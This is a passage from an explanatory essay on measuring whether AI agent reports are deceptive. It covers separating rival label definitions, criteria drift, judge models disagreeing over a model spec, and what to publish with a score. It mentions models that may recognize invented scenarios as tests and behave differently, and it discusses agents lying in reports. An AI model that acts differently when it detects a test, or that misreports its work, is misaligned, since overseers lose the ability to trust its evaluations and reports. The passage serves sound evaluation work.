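| Annotator B | **93** | 59 | 43 | 77 |
| Judge | 48 | 78 | **92** | 62 |

Annotator A follows D2, Annotator B follows D1, and the judge follows D3. But every pair of labelers agreed on at least 95% of the 40 plain truths and plain lies.

A few separating cases can be strong evidence. Suppose a labeler slips on one case in ten, whichever definition they follow. Each label that fits D2 and not D1 then multiplies the odds in favor of D2 by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and each label that fits only D1 divides them by 9. If an annotator sees five honest mistakes and marks only one as deceptive, the odds shift toward D2 by a factor of

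$$\frac{9^4}{9^1} = 9^3 = 729$$

This assumes that the slips are independent. If all five cases contain the same confusing phrase, they may be worth little more than one.

The company also needs a random sample of real reports to estimate how often each labeler makes mistakes. The judge flagged none of the 20 plain truths, but that is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. If 900 of every 1,000 real reports are plain truths, even a 5% error rate would add 45 false alarms.

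The company can now do one of three things:

- **Revise the rubric.** Annotator B and the judge both read "misleads" in a reasonable way, so the company should state that honest mistakes and misleading truths don't count, and that a lie counts even if it happens to be true.
- **Split the label.** If the company cares about misleading truths as well, it can add a second label for them and report two rates.
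- **Report the definitions that remain possible.** Without any lies that happen to be true, Annotator A's labels would fit D2 and the combined definition equally well (77 of 80). The company could then say that it doesn't know which of the two A follows.

After revising the rubric, the company should test it on new cases. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built datasets for probes of concepts such as ambition. They revised their labeling prompt until it was over 90% accurate on at least 360 hand-labeled examples. If they used those examples to revise the prompt, its accuracy on new examples is probably lower. Lin recommends setting aside examples that nobody uses for revision.

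### Criteria that change during grading

People often don't know exactly what they want from a label until they have used it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers grade a model's attempts to extract well-known names from tweets. Two developers at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to accept those in which most items were proper nouns. One of the two also admitted to giving bad grades just to be consistent with earlier ones. Shankar and colleagues call the change in standards *criteria drift*. They doubt that more time would have ended it, because the developers were adapting their criteria to the model's output.

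Some of these changes are improvements. One developer hadn't considered whether "Nike" should count if the tweet said "#Nike", and had to decide. But relaxing a standard because a model keeps failing it is more worrying, since a worse model will then get an easier test.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of their overall ratings was only 0.586, where 1 is perfect. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The study is better evidence that individual ratings are inconsistent than that standards moved in one direction, despite its title.

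The researchers also tuned an AI system to pick ideas that suited the first round of ratings. Its apparent improvement in the second round disappeared once they subtracted the change in the repeated idea's ratings. Evaluators who compare models months apart can make the same correction if they include some old items in each new batch.

Recent projects try to settle most changes to label definitions early. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot items to find gaps in the guidelines before the main annotation began. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts revising a set of definitions set aside the cases they couldn't resolve and returned to them once the definitions were clearer. Users of the scoring tool in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) recorded their own score whenever they disagreed with the tool's, which gradually gave them a small test set.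 Whenever a definition changes, someone has to regrade the earlier items, or the final score will combine grades based on different definitions.

### One specification, several readings

People can read a definition differently even after its text is settled. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on more than 300,000 generated requests in which two values conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting that promises a 50% saving on computing costs, with no caveats. The models' answers differed substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

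The researchers then gave three judge models OpenAI's full published specification for its models' behavior and asked whether 5,000 answers from OpenAI models complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers as violations or unclear, o3 flagged 35.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of answers, compared with the 51% to 54% expected by chance given their flag rates. Kappa across all three judges was 0.42.

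The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather than oversights. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. o3 passed the answer because nothing in it was false. Claude failed it because leaving out well-established theories conflicted with the specification's emphasis on factual accuracy. The two judges disagreed about whether a standard of accuracy covers omissions, much as D1 and D3 differ on misleading truths.

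The way researchers combine such judges' verdicts can change the result. On the requests where OpenAI's models differed most from one another, all five models failed 9.7% of the time if a majority of judges had to object, and 49.4% of the time if one objection was enough. The requests were deliberately difficult and the judges are now old, so these figures don't show how often current judges would disagree about ordinary requests. But they are a good reason to give each judge the separating cases, even if all the judges use the same rubric.

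### What the test can miss

Some separating cases are so rare that researchers have to invent them, and a model may recognize an invented situation as a test and behave differently than it would in real use. When Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts from MASK and asked who had probably written them, it often guessed an AI researcher.

The cases also can't rule out a definition that nobody listed. For example, annotator A may use "deceptive" to mean "contradicts the last log that the agent read". This definition gives the same labels as D2 on all five kinds of case, but not when the agent has good reason to think the log is wrong. If the agent ignores a faulty log and correctly reports a pass, A would call the report deceptive even though the agent believed it.

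A precise definition may also leave out something people care about. Wiegmann and colleagues gave 400 people 14 stories in which a speaker implied something the speaker believed to be false. Participants judged the speaker to be lying in ten of the stories. A company that uses D2 and announces that its agent "never lies" could mislead many readers, even if its labelers apply D2 perfectly. Adcock and Collier treat disputes about which definition to adopt as separate from the validity of a measurement, so even perfect agreement with D2 cannot show that D2 was the right choice. The company could at least avoid overclaiming by using a narrower name, such as "reports that the agent took to be false".

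### What to publish with a score

Wallach and colleagues recommend that every published measurement come with its definition, its instruments and the checks researchers ran on them. Lin's checklist also includes the exact prompts, the model version and date, the reason for the label's name, and any failures or redesigns. But Harvey and colleagues cite a finding that many papers don't describe their annotation process at all.

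For a label like "deceptive", evaluators should also publish the rival definitions they considered and the results for each kind of case that those definitions would label differently. If they used several judges, they should explain how they combined the judges' labels. If the definition changed during grading, they should say whether they regraded the earlier items.

This need not take up much space. The company in the example could write the following note, again with invented numbers:

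> "Deceptive" means that the agent stated something it represented as false. Honest mistakes and true but misleading statements don't count. In a pilot, labelers followed three different definitions, so we revised the rubric once and regraded every item. On 100 new cases, the judge matched our definition 94 times. In four of its six errors, it marked a true but misleading statement as deceptive. We did not test role play or cases where the agent had reason to distrust its tools.
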